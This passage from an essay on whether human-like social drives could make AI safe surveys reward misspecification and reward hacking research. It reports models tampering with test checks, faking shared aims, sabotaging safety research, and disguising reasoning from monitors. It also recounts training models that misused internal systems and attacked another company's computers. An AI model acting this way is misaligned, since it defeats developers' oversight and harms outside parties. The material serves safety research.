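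n / (1 + (n − 1) · c)

independent ones. With c at 0.01, a billion lives count as 1,000,000,000 / 10,000,001, or about 100. The next table gives the result for other correlations.

| Correlation between lives | A billion lives count as | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000,000 | 3 in a billion |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 26% |

Nobody has measured c for human kindness, and the correction comes from the statistics of averages, so these figures are only rough. But they show that the number of people matters very little. When c is 0.01, ten thousand lives count as 99 independent ones, and the remaining 999,990,000 of a billion add only one more. Variety matters much more because it lowers c. Experimenters have an advantage here because they can deliberately vary their agents' bodies, worlds and learning algorithms in ways that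 humans never were.

The calculation also falsely assumes that human social drives have never failed in anyone. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose typical features include a lack of remorse and shallow emotions, so its frequency is a rough measure of how often these drives fail badly. In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) combined 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults and estimated a rate of 4.5%. The rate was 1.2% with the most respected instrument, the PCL-R. An examiner scores a person on its 20 items, for up to 40 points, and the usual threshold for psychopathy is 30.

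Other figures vary widely, and *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* mentions studies with rates of up to 6%, 12% and even 21% in some groups. The PCL-R is biased because Robert Hare developed it with prisoners and it includes items such as juvenile delinquency, so a callous person who obeys the law can get a fairly low score. Psychopathy also seems to be a matter of degree, so any threshold is partly arbitrary. A reasonable estimate for severe cases is 1% to 5%, which leaves out ordinary callousness in the rest of the population.

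People with psychopathy are overrepresented among those who do serious harm. *Adverse childhood events and self-harming behaviours among individuals in Ontario forensic system* found psychopathy in 7.49% of 590 forensic patients, and cites a pooled rate of 27.8% among people charged with homicide. Some of this overrepresentation is circular, because the PCL-R, a checklist for assessing psychopathy, counts criminal behaviour towards the score.

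A failure rate of 1.2% would be much worse in an AI than in people. In a city of a million adults, it means about 12,000 psychopaths, whom the other 988,000 people can keep in check. An AI developer would probably train one system and run a million copies of it. They would all have the same motives, so c would be 1 and the million copies would count as a single trial. If the AI's drives failed as often as human ones, there would be a 1.2% chance that every copy was a psychopath.

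### When a drive is weak or missing

A researcher who wants to know what a drive does can delete it from an artificial agent's reward function, leave everything else unchanged and train the agent again. Natural versions of this experiment are much messier, but they are still valuable because they involve people, who can talk, make long plans and deceive others.

One well-known case is a man known as EVR, who kept the accounts of a home-building firm. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* recounts that after surgeons removed a tumour at the front of his brain, he performed normally on cognitive tests but lost his social judgement. He went bankrupt, and his wife and friends left him. EVR had behaved well for most of his life and presumably still knew how to, but children with similar injuries may never learn. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, damage to this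 region before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that resists all attempts at correction.

EVR's injury may have affected something more like his value function than a social drive. The damaged region belongs to the cortex, which in Byrnes's theory learns from reward but does not compute it. In the simulated mouse, the equivalent would be erasing part of the table while leaving the reward for food in place.

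Larger collections of cases have the same problem. Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, gathered 61 cases of people who became aggressive after an injury to one part of the brain. No single region was damaged in most cases. The researchers used scans of 1,000 healthy people to determine which areas each injured spot normally works with. They linked the injury to a network involved in motivation in 14 cases and to one involved in self-control in the other 47, including 25 people who had committed crimes. Many of these people may have had normal drives that they could no longer keep in check.

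Injuries to the hypothalamus should be more informative, since Byrnes thinks many of the drives are there. Craniopharyngiomas are rare tumours that grow in and around the hypothalamus. Patients often overeat pathologically, according to *The oxytocin system in patients with craniopharyngioma*, and many have emotional and behavioural problems. This fits the idea that their drives are damaged. But *Prevalence of Neurobehavioral, Social, and Emotional Dysfunction* warns that the social problems probably have several causes, including hormone imbalances and damage to the frontal lobes. Many patients have also had radiation treatment.

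Daughters, Manstead and Rees (2017), in *Hypopituitarism is associated with lower oxytocin concentrations and reduced empathic ability*, tested 35 patients with damage to the pituitary gland or its connection to the hypothalamus. The patients rated their own empathy at about 2.2 on average, while 20 healthy people rated theirs at about 2.5. The patients were also worse at telling what people felt from photographs of their eyes. The researchers suspected a lack of oxytocin, but their evidence for this is weak. The difference in oxytocin was significant only after they merged two patient groups and removed an outlier, and oxytocin levels did not explain how well people recognised facial expressions. The agent that could see its partner's hunger but did not share food also shows that recognising a feeling is different from caring about it.

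A later experiment tested the oxytocin system more directly. The drug MDMA, or ecstasy, makes people feel close to others. *Oxytocin*, a review from 2025, reports that one dose raised the hormone's level eightfold in healthy adults. The dose had no such effect in patients who lack vasopressin, a related hormone from the same part of the hypothalamus. These patients also felt little or nothing of the drug's pleasant effects. However, the injury that stopped their oxytocin may have damaged other things as well. Giving such patients oxytocin would be a better test, and *Oxytocin substitution therapy in patients with AVP deficiency (central diabetes insipidus)* describes the plan for a trial that compares it with a placebo.

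Early deprivation shows that drives are not sufficient either. Byrnes mentions feral children and the children of Romania's orphanages as extreme cases of a bad start in life. These children presumably had normal genes for social drives, so whatever went wrong came from their experience. His view is that suitable social instincts plus suitable life experience lead to an AI with good values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, makes the complementary point that loving parents could help an AI only if someone had built in the right response to being loved.

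Most variation between people is less dramatic, but Byrnes thinks it may be the most useful. He believes personalities differ largely because genes set each inborn drive to a different strength. Someone building an AI would want to know which settings produce people who seek the truth rather than people who say what their listeners want to hear. If Byrnes is right, research on personality already contains much of the answer, but nobody has worked it out.

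One defender of Turner and Pope's argument sees human variation as a reason for optimism. Picking the most caring person out of 1,000 amounts to about 10 bits of selection, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. If so little selection makes a large difference, whatever produces caring could probably produce more of it, and an engineer could apply far more selection. This is a good point as long as the differences come from something an engineer can adjust. If they come mainly from luck or upbringing, an engineer would learn little about how to build a better one by picking the best of 1,000 people.

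### Designs nobody would have invented

Brains may also contain useful mechanisms that no engineer would think of. Byrnes's best example concerns honesty. He wants an AI that tries to find out what is true and tells people, even when they would rather hear something else. Simply rewarding it for pleasing its listeners would produce flattery.

Byrnes thinks some people become honest indirectly. They are born with a strong dislike of confusion, so they enjoy understanding things and admire others who explain things well. Approval Reward makes them want to be someone they would admire, and they come to take pride in their own honesty. He calls this the desire-first pathway because the pride grows out of something the person already enjoys.

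In the person-first pathway, pride comes from other people's tastes. A child might learn everything about Disney princesses because older children at school think it is cool, not because she loves the films. Byrnes distrusts this pathway as a way of making an AI honest. An AI that wants a particular person's approval will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because seeming honest earns that approval.

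Byrnes admits that he would never have proposed such a convoluted design without the human example. He is partly terrified by the idea of relying on it in a superintelligent AI, but also partly encouraged, because if the human brain contains one useful design that nobody would have thought of, it may well contain more. He does not expect the best AI design to copy the human one, and hopes to find a more general principle behind it.

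Without the example of people, a researcher searching for an honest agent would probably not think of including a dislike of confusion among the candidate rewards. This is a reason to study people, but not necessarily their brains. Byrnes arrived at the idea largely by thinking about his own character, and he remains unsure about one of the steps. Experiments with artificial agents can also produce surprises, such as the penalty for thirst that Singh and colleagues did not plan for. Thornley and colleagues did not need an animal example to design a reward meant to make agents indifferent to when they are shut down.

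### Inside and outside the human range

Byrnes says there are two ways to argue that an AI with human drives would be safe. The easy one works only for an AI within the human range in every respect. Everything we know about people would then apply to it, so its builders could look at how people behave.

Byrnes doesn't expect anyone to build such an AI. He expects a real one to have a different upbringing and an incomplete set of drives, and it could have ten times as many artificial neurons as would fit in a human skull. Its builders would need the hard argument, which means explaining exactly how people's morals form and then working out what each difference from a human would change. He compares this explanation to a whole textbook that nobody has written yet.

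Even the effect of greater intelligence on goodness is unclear. Byrnes considers both the mathematician Emmy Noether and William Shockley brilliant, but Noether was by all accounts a good person, while he despises Shockley. He sees no obvious connection between intelligence and goodness in people, and says that even if there were one, he would hesitate to extrapolate it far beyond humans.

Evolution favored traits that helped genes survive, whether or not they made people good, which is one reason to expect trouble outside the human range. In Scientific American's *The Evolution and Cultivation of Compassion for the Dark Side*, the psychologist Paul Gilbert explains that some animals have hundreds of offspring and abandon them, while others have a few and look after them. Caring evolved in the second kind because it helped their genes survive, and it later extended to friends and even strangers.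 Human kindness is partly a side effect of parental care, and it evolved alongside spite and the desire for status, which helped the same genes survive.

Some critics call copying human drives naive, because an AI will not be under the evolutionary pressures that made empathy useful. Turner answers that the same reasoning would prove that aeroplanes can't fly, since nobody bred them for flight. Evolution built a learning process that often produces empathy, and engineers can study it without repeating its history. This is a good answer, but it doesn't solve the problem of the unwanted drives. Byrnes suggests removing spite by making the AI treat everyone as a friend, but he worries that this might interfere with its empathy. On his theory, people understand someone else's emotion by briefly simulating it, so an AI that could not feel spite might fail to recognise it in others.

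Human drives also misfire in surroundings that people have created. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and people then invented contraception. If the fitness measure F is the number of offspring, the reward function stopped promoting F once the agents were clever enough to change their environment. Most people are glad of this, but an AI's builders, whose role corresponds to evolution's, would consider the same outcome in their system specification gaming.

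How much these flaws matter depends on what the AI is for. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) agrees that small flaws in an AI's motives could be dangerous if it pursued long-term goals with extreme determination. But he argues that nobody needs to build such an AI, and that a more limited one could be safe even with imperfect or rather alien motives.

### Decency and power

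People mostly live among others about as strong as themselves. They may behave well because they expect to meet the same people again, or because someone might catch them behaving badly. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that the norms and institutions that constrain people do not constrain AI systems. *Alignment is social* goes further and describes getting self-interested people to act well as the basic alignment problem of human societies. On this view, some of what looks like human goodness is a response to pressure from courts, employers and neighbours.

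Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether decency would survive in an AI far more powerful than everyone else. He presents the question as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, both of whom express his own views.

The pessimist argues that a superintelligent AI that wanted people to admire it could brainwash them into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more. He thinks honesty is no safer. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A sufficiently capable AI could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, so it would have no such thought to hold it back. The pessimist concludes that Approval Reward makes people cooperate only as long as they can catch and shame one another.

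The optimist replies that Approval Reward also leads to pride, which does not depend on an audience. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. They cannot gain anything by brainwashing a cartoon character, because it does not exist. The pessimist accepts that such pride exists but doubts that it lasts without contact with real people. People can lose their bearings in isolation, and they do so when they have unchecked power over others. As a counterexample, the optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in the optimist's view, stayed sane and humble. The example is debatable, since Lee's government imprisoned political opponents without trial. Lee also never had the kind of power that worries the pessimist, because even a dictator depends on soldiers and cooks who could turn against him.

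The optimist then suggests that if people need occasional contact with reality to stay decent, an engineer might find the setting that causes this need and change it in an AI. The pessimist thinks the need is more fundamental than a setting. An AI that keeps adjusting its sense of right and wrong to new feedback may eventually learn from feedback that no longer means what its builders intended, but if it stops adjusting, its old lessons will no longer fit once the world changes.

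Finally, the optimist points out that Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind it. But disagreeing with people in public hardly bothers him, although he knows it annoys them and makes them think less of him. Fear of disapproval can't explain both. He seems to be protecting an image of himself as honest and correct, which would still matter to him if no one could ever catch him.

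Byrnes believes that some human motives would survive an extreme difference in power, but only in an AI set up in the right way. His argument about his own honesty is appealing but weak evidence, because he has spent his whole life among people who could catch him being dishonest. He can't tell by introspection what he would be like if nobody had ever been able to catch him.

Some people do care about those who are much weaker than they are. Commenters on Turner and Pope's argument give the examples of parents, who care about their small children, and vegans, who care about pigs. Neither the children nor the pigs have power over the people who care about them. This concern is selective, since most people eat pigs. Another commenter suggests that healthy, strong people support protection for the weak partly because they might become weak themselves. An AI that never expected to become weak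 would lack this reason.

Power would also expose a flaw in sympathy itself. Byrnes expects that an AI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and that a powerful one might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. People seldom go nearly this far. Byrnes credits Approval Reward, but it probably helps that few people have had the means. He reasons that a very strong Sympathy Reward would override everything else and a very weak one would do nothing, so there should be a useful range in between. Nobody knows where that range is, and the strength found in humans may not be right for an AI that can do far more than a human.

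### Who counts

A kind AI could still be kind to the wrong beings. In humans, the inborn detectors for other people help determine who receives sympathy. Byrnes points out that they reliably pick out family members and ignore bacteria, but that people disagree about much of what lies in between, such as whether to care about the feelings of flies. A person may think of bees as little machines, then begin to care about them after reading an article or noticing that their friends care.

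If an AI drew its circle of concern too narrowly, it might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria. *Social drives 1* describes how this happens among humans. An observer may not respond to someone as a person, perhaps because he notices only their deformities or thinks of them as an automaton. An AI that could predict people in great detail might easily come to see them as automatons. Sympathy even gives it a motive to do so, just as it gives people a motive to look away.

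If the circle were too wide, the AI might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears instead of people. Byrnes considers Blake Lemoine, the engineer who tried to help Google's chatbot LaMDA, a real example. He also speculates that in Mesopotamia before about 1300 BC, realistic statues looked alive to adults, which would explain why people fed and dressed them and took them to visit other statues. If he is right, human drives stayed the same while what triggered them changed with the culture, so a builder could not rely on the drives alone to determine how wide the circle is.

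A builder also couldn't rely on current detectors. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* describes an image classifier that correctly identified a photograph of a chihuahua, but labeled the dog a microwave after someone added a little noise that people can't see. An AI whose sympathy depended on such a classifier could stop caring about a person because of an equally trivial change to an image. Human vision is much more robust, and nobody fully understands why. The article gives this as one reason to study brains.

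Byrnes is inclined to have an AI care about people specifically. The AI would then treat animals well to the extent that people want that. Someone who thinks animals matter for their own sake will not find this adequate. Neuroscience might explain how people come to care about some beings and not others, but it could not settle this disagreement about which ones an AI should care about.

### Which of this requires brain circuits?

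We can know that kind and intelligent people exist without brain scans. The failure rates come from interviews and questionnaires, and the evidence on power comes from history and everyday life. A researcher can use all of this, without knowing any neuroscience, to choose which drives to try and which situations to test them in. For example, the researcher could gradually make a helpful agent stronger than its partner and see whether it still helps.

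Brain circuits matter for explaining why people behave as they do. Sympathy, the wish to be liked and fear of punishment can all lead to the same act of kindness, but they would lead to very different acts in an AI with nothing to fear. EVR's injury changed his behaviour, but we cannot tell from that change whether the injury damaged a drive or something he had learned. Psychologists can compare how compassion and the wish for approval vary between people, but only tracing the circuits could confirm Byrnes's proposal that both come from the same circuit.

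Byrnes wants to understand social drives as well as he thinks we understand parts of hunger. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he points out that the hunger cells in the hypothalamus also reduce an animal's fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain, which makes sense when food is short. He expects similar small circuits to underlie the drive to be liked, and wants to know exactly what they compute. The hard safety argument depends on this kind of knowledge, because builders cannot predict what a modified drive will do in an unfamiliar setting if they only know how the original behaves in familiar ones.

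An experimenter who writes a reward function knows its rule. If agents with that rule reproduced human behaviour, including its typical failures, this would be some evidence that the rule resembles ours, but not proof, since quite different rules can produce the same behaviour. Brain data could eliminate some of these rules, but the most complete data are a long way off. Byrnes thinks that a full wiring map of a human brain, with an enormous amount of interpretation, might provide a complete model of human emotions. He doesn't know how to get such a model soon, so he plans to try to match existing personality research to his list of drives.

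## Do findings in small agents hold for more capable ones?

An experimenter knows exactly which reward function an artificial agent has, but the agents that learned to share food did so in corridors and on small grids. Their behaviour matters for AI safety only if some of it persists when agents are much more capable and act in environments that nobody designed for them. Nobody seems to have tested this for a helpful drive, though researchers have tested it for simpler goals, such as fetching a coin, and for deliberately flawed rewards.

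### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, and rewarded them only for reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the enemies skilfully but mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

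The reward function was correct. In training, going for the coin and going right always earned the same reward, so the agents could not learn from it which of the two to pursue. Going right was apparently easier to learn.

Other agents made similar mistakes. One learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went to the gem. Another got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to pick up every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

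The CoinRun agents had a critic, which is a learned value function, and an actor, which learned to choose actions using the critic's estimates. The critic gave high estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. The researchers then let the agent pass through that wall. An agent seeking the states its critic rated highly would have stayed there, but it kept going right in all 114 cases. The reward function, the value function and the behaviour therefore corresponded to three different goals, which were getting the coin, reaching the wall and moving right. An agent that planned by consulting its value function would presumably be more consistent, but it would still have sought the wall instead of the coin.

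When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. In the maze, by contrast, an agent trained to find cheese near one corner kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another solution, in which the agent kept learning in the new levels without reward information and then pursued the coin correctly.

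This is only partly encouraging for someone who wants to build a drive to care about people. The researchers could move the coin because they knew what the agents might confuse it with. Someone who trains an agent to help others might not notice, for example, that everyone it helped was about as strong as it was. Designers also cannot safely include a few training levels in which the agent really has the power to overrule them, so they have to extrapolate to that case.

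### Stronger agents and flawed rewards

In CoinRun, the agents learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when the reward is slightly wrong and the agents become more capable. In one simulation, an agent controls a car that is about to join a motorway. The designers want short journeys, but they reward a high average speed across all cars. Agents with small neural networks let the car merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that nobody on the motorway had to brake.

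Suppose there are ten cars and the reward is their average speed. If the last car merges, all ten drive at 25 metres per second. If it stays stopped on the ramp, the other nine drive at 30 and the average is 27, so the reward is higher even though one driver can't get onto the road.

Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed rewards in four simulations and varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the rewards, performance on the true goal fell as the networks grew, abruptly in four cases. Someone who had tested only small networks in the motorway simulation would have concluded that rewarding speed was safe. They warn that extrapolating a visible trend would not predict every such change.

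The other four rewards did not cause this kind of damage. In a game about flying a plane along a river, the researchers rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although their true goal was a high score. Larger networks shot less but survived longer, and scored more points because they got further. In a simulated epidemic, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both infections and the average level of restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the true goal included the political cost of acting before people could see the danger, but a designer who left out that cost might have counted it as a success.

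Byrnes expects such problems from any agent that finds inventive solutions. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues there is no principled difference between meeting a specification in a clever way and exploiting a loophole in it. The motorway agent, for example, found a solution its designers had not thought of, which was bad only because it went against wishes they had not stated.

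### Cheating in language models

Much of the newer research on flawed rewards concerns language models. Developers often reward a model when code it writes passes automatic tests, so it can earn reward either by solving the task or by tampering with the tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) is a survey of the evidence written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that is very worried about advanced AI. According to the survey, more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but it is unclear whether they cheat more often. In two comparisons they generally did, except for the GPT models in one and the Claude models in the other. In a third, more capable models cheated less.

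Telling a model not to cheat may not help much. In a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a model cheated in 80% of its attempts at a task. It cheated just as often when METR asked it not to, and in 95% of attempts when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small test to find out where cheating comes from. A model has to combine some numbers to reach a target, as in 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. It writes its answer in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the program that checks the answer. The reward depends on whether the check passes. The researchers also calculate whether the answer is correct, but don't show the model the result.

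Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then gave the other models about 15,600 examples written by a stronger model, which had cheated in 1.2% of them. After that, most of the larger models learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one eventually cheated more than 96% of the time. The smaller models mostly did not learn to cheat, nor did one of the larger ones. In a separate experiment, however, even small models learned to cheat when 5% to 20% of the examples contained cheating. The cheating also spread to other programming tasks.

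The reward function was the same throughout, and a few examples seen beforehand accounted for most of the difference in results. In IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, by contrast, models found exploits spontaneously in nearly every case. Some of these tasks rewarded cheating from the start, which made it easier to discover. Each result therefore applies to a particular combination of reward, task and earlier learning. Similarly, a reward function that worked with one learning algorithm often did badly with another.

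### From cheating to wider misalignment

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model which learns to cheat may start to misbehave in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes the design. MacDiarmid's team started with a pretrained model and told it about several ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through artificial documents added to its training data. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its products. The models learned to cheat, and in unrelated tests they also cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims, although the programming tasks had not rewarded any of this.

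*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports three changes that reduced the spread from cheating to other bad behaviour. The first was to stop the cheating. The second was to add varied safety training based on human feedback, though Rogero notes that this kind of training removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. The third was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still cheats, but the cheating no longer makes its behaviour worse in other ways.

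Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with four openly available models. They averaged the rate of misaligned behaviour over six tests. In one test, the model works as an assistant at a trading firm and can frame a human colleague to gain influence.

| Model | Where it learned of the cheats | Average over six tests | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
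| Olmo 7B | Instructions | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 6.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instructions | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, two runs | Documents | 12.8% and 10.0% | 65% and 39% |
| Olmo 32B, two runs | Documents | 6.3% and 5.7% | 25% and 15% |

The models cheated consistently, but most of the wider misalignment appeared in one or two tests. The GPT-OSS models did not learn to cheat from documents alone. The largest of the four models showed little additional misalignment even when it cheated. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes another experiment in which models cheated without becoming seriously misaligned.

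Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in another openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating. Their misalignment score, from 0 to 1, combined an AI auditor's ratings with two tests like the one about the trading firm. The models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and models trained with inoculation prompting scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

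They then tried to give the model the same idea before reinforcement learning began, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to defend this view, even in a debate. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than before, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the original training text had already taught the model to associate cheating with bad character, and that the documents were too weak to break that association. Creating a new association was easier. After about 19,000 documents linked cheating with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, learning to cheat made the model reason that way more often. This result makes their explanation more plausible, though they tested only one model and one set of programming tasks.

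The remedies are also less reliable than they look. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that several fixes can leave misbehaviour that appears only in situations resembling the training. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure computer code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked it to format them like code. Inoculation prompting also left misbehaviour of this kind. These models learned by imitating examples, so the figures may not apply directly to reinforcement learning, but good behaviour in an ordinary test is weak evidence that a remedy has worked.

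### Agents without a library

Some of these findings may not apply to an agent trained from scratch. Byrnes considers language models poor evidence about brain-like agents, and he has a good case on the wider misalignment. If that misalignment depends on an association learned from text, an agent that has never read anything would lack the association, and might learn to cheat at one task without behaving differently elsewhere. It would also gain nothing from inoculation prompting, which works through the meaning of words.

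The same reasoning applies to good behaviour. A small amount of training can make a language model act like a helpful assistant because it has read about helpful people. If researchers rewarded such a model for helping and it became kind in many new situations, the kindness might come mostly from what it had read. The researchers could not conclude that the same reward would make an agent kind if it had to learn from experience what people are.

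Exploitation of flawed rewards is different, because it occurs in both kinds of system. It appeared in the motorway agents, which were not trained on text, and in two of the models tested by Khalifa and colleagues, which learned to cheat without examples despite extensive training on text. Rogero also describes an experiment in which researchers taught o3, an OpenAI model, what its users and developers wanted and what the program that graded it would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward, increasingly so as training progressed. This suggests that reinforcement learning can gradually replace some of the motives that a model picked up from text.

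Byrnes's distinction would matter less for future language models if they owed most of their abilities to reinforcement learning. Current models are useful evidence about how reinforcement learning affects a mind that already has human concepts, but poor evidence about where a mind without them would get its motives.

### Penalties and concealment

Byrnes has three arguments against simply trying reward functions on small agents and scaling up whatever works. The first is that behaviourist rewards teach an agent to avoid being caught. A short calculation shows why a small agent might not reveal the problem. Suppose a lie earns an agent a reward of 1, and the designer imposes a penalty of 10 whenever someone detects it. If people detect a share d of its lies, the average reward for lying is

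1 − 10 · d

A clumsy agent whose lies are caught 30% of the time gets an average reward of −2 per lie and learns to be honest. A more capable agent may be able to tell which lies people are likely to notice. If it tells only lies with a 5% chance of detection, it averages 0.5 per lie and keeps lying. Under the same reward function, lying pays off once the chance of detection falls below 10%. An experimenter who studied only clumsy agents would correctly report that the penalty makes those agents honest.

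There is some evidence from language models that findings in small agents hold for more capable ones. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can catch cheating by monitoring that reasoning. Rogero reports that when developers make the monitor's verdict part of the reward, a model can learn to disguise its reasoning and continue to cheat.

This result supports Byrnes's prediction but complicates his remedy. Written reasoning gives some evidence of what a model is thinking, so a reward based on it is arguably not purely behaviourist, yet such a reward also led to concealment. Byrnes could reply that writing is just another kind of behaviour and that a reward function should depend on the agent's internal states. The designer would then need a way to read those states that stays accurate as the agent learns, and nobody has shown that this is possible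 in a capable agent.

Models can also produce misleading reasoning when training doesn't penalize honest reasoning. When Golechha and colleagues penalized models for drifting too far from the original model, some learned to cheat while writing as if they were trying to solve the problem.

Detection can still work. When Jose and Stastny removed the flaws from their programming tasks, the models did not learn to cheat and the wider misalignment did not appear. A designer can keep d high in the calculation by improving the tests as quickly as the agent improves. Byrnes's argument is strongest where the tests are hardest to improve. For example, judging whether an agent really cares about someone is much harder than checking a sum.

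### Correcting an agent that expects correction

The second argument is that the usual loop of training an agent, inspecting it and correcting the reward fails once the agent can anticipate the correction. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes adds that an agent has a reason to resist correction if it cares about the state of the world weeks or months from now, because a correction could prevent it from bringing that state about. He thinks an AI without any such preferences would accomplish little and would lose out to one that had them. But he thinks a capable agent can have other preferences too, since people also care about what they are doing at the moment and how they do it.

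At present, repeatedly finding and fixing exploits often works. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a recent language model, describes how the model's developers used a separate AI agent to look for ways to cheat in the training tasks. They fixed what it found and ran it again until it could find no successful exploit in any task. This procedure is sensible, but it shows only that one agent found no more exploits, and a later, more capable model might find some.

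An episode at OpenAI in 2026 went much worse. According to Rogero, models in training misused one of the company's internal systems for over two months, and OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. OpenAI removed their access, repaired the weaknesses and continued the training. Within days the models had found another way to use the system, and shortly afterwards they attacked computers at another company, Hugging Face. By the time OpenAI intervened, the models had already received weeks of reward for the behaviour it wanted to remove. The episode shows that a loop of inspection and correction can fail if the inspection comes too late, even if the models neither expect correction nor care about the distant future. It is not evidence that these models did either.

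Anthropic's study also provides some evidence of the more worrying kind of failure. Some models in it pretended to share their developers' aims, which is roughly what Byrnes expects from an agent that foresees correction. Researchers noticed the pretence, so the loop was still working, but they noticed it partly because the models wrote out their reasoning, which a brain-like agent might not do.

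This argument limits what a successful reward-design experiment can prove. A small agent that cannot imagine being retrained behaves the same way whether or not anyone will inspect it, so its behaviour in a test is representative. The same test becomes less informative as agents become more capable. Researchers can learn a lot about a drive from small agents, but they need some other reason to believe that it will keep working in more capable ones.

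### A set with no good members

Instead of designing a social drive by hand, some researchers hope to search automatically for reward functions that lead to cooperation, for example by letting many agents interact in a simulation. Byrnes's third argument is that even an excellent method for adjusting a hundred settings cannot help if every reward function those settings can produce is bad. He thinks the field first needs new theory to find a set of reward functions that includes some good ones.

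A search can find a good reward function only if its candidates include one. The thirsty animal on the grid could acquire a drive to drink only because Singh and colleagues had included thirst among the candidates. But it is hard to know in advance that a set contains nothing good. Newer methods let a language model write any reward function it can express as a program, which is a much larger set than a hundred settings. If a good reward function fits in a program of reasonable length, that set contains it, and the remaining difficulty is recognising it.

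Suppose one of 1,000 candidate reward functions is good. Agents trained on it always pass a test of kindness, but so do agents trained on 10% of the bad ones. After one test, about 100 bad candidates remain alongside the good one. After three independent tests, only about one bad candidate remains, and the researchers have an even chance of picking the good one. If there was no good candidate to begin with, the tests would leave the researchers with a bad one that looks good. And if the agents are capable enough to recognise a test, those trained on any of the 999 bad candidates might pass every time.

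With such a large set, the third argument depends on the first two. A search needs a test that capable agents cannot pass by pretending, and researchers will lack one if Byrnes is right about concealment and correction. His third argument is less convincing for small agents, which cannot pretend. Yoshida and Man compared only four versions and found a reward that made their agents help.

Byrnes concedes that even the right kind of reward function would probably have adjustable strengths, and that nobody could predict the best values without trial and error. He thinks that people at either extreme of nearly any drive end up with serious psychological problems, and says he would not know where to begin guessing the right values except from data. So on his view, experiments would still be needed to set the strength of a drive, even if theory and neuroscience could supply its form.

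He finds this prospect frightening because the strengths that work in a test may not work in the real world. The envy and guilt of the agents in Cleanup and Harvest are a small example. Their strengths worked in games about apples, and there is no reason to expect the same strengths to suit an agent with different options. Trial and error would have to continue as the agent became more capable, at least until it was no longer safe.

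### Tests in simulated societies

Jacob Cannell is more optimistic about such trials. He proposes raising AI systems in simulated societies, where researchers can test their altruism in stages before giving them any real power. He expects simulations to remain the most effective way to develop and test AI, and thinks they will develop from modern video games and contain realistic people. He also thinks the human brain has fewer inborn drives than Byrnes supposes. In his view, curiosity and the wish to control one's surroundings explain a great deal, and much of the rest develops from empathy and what a person learns about other minds.

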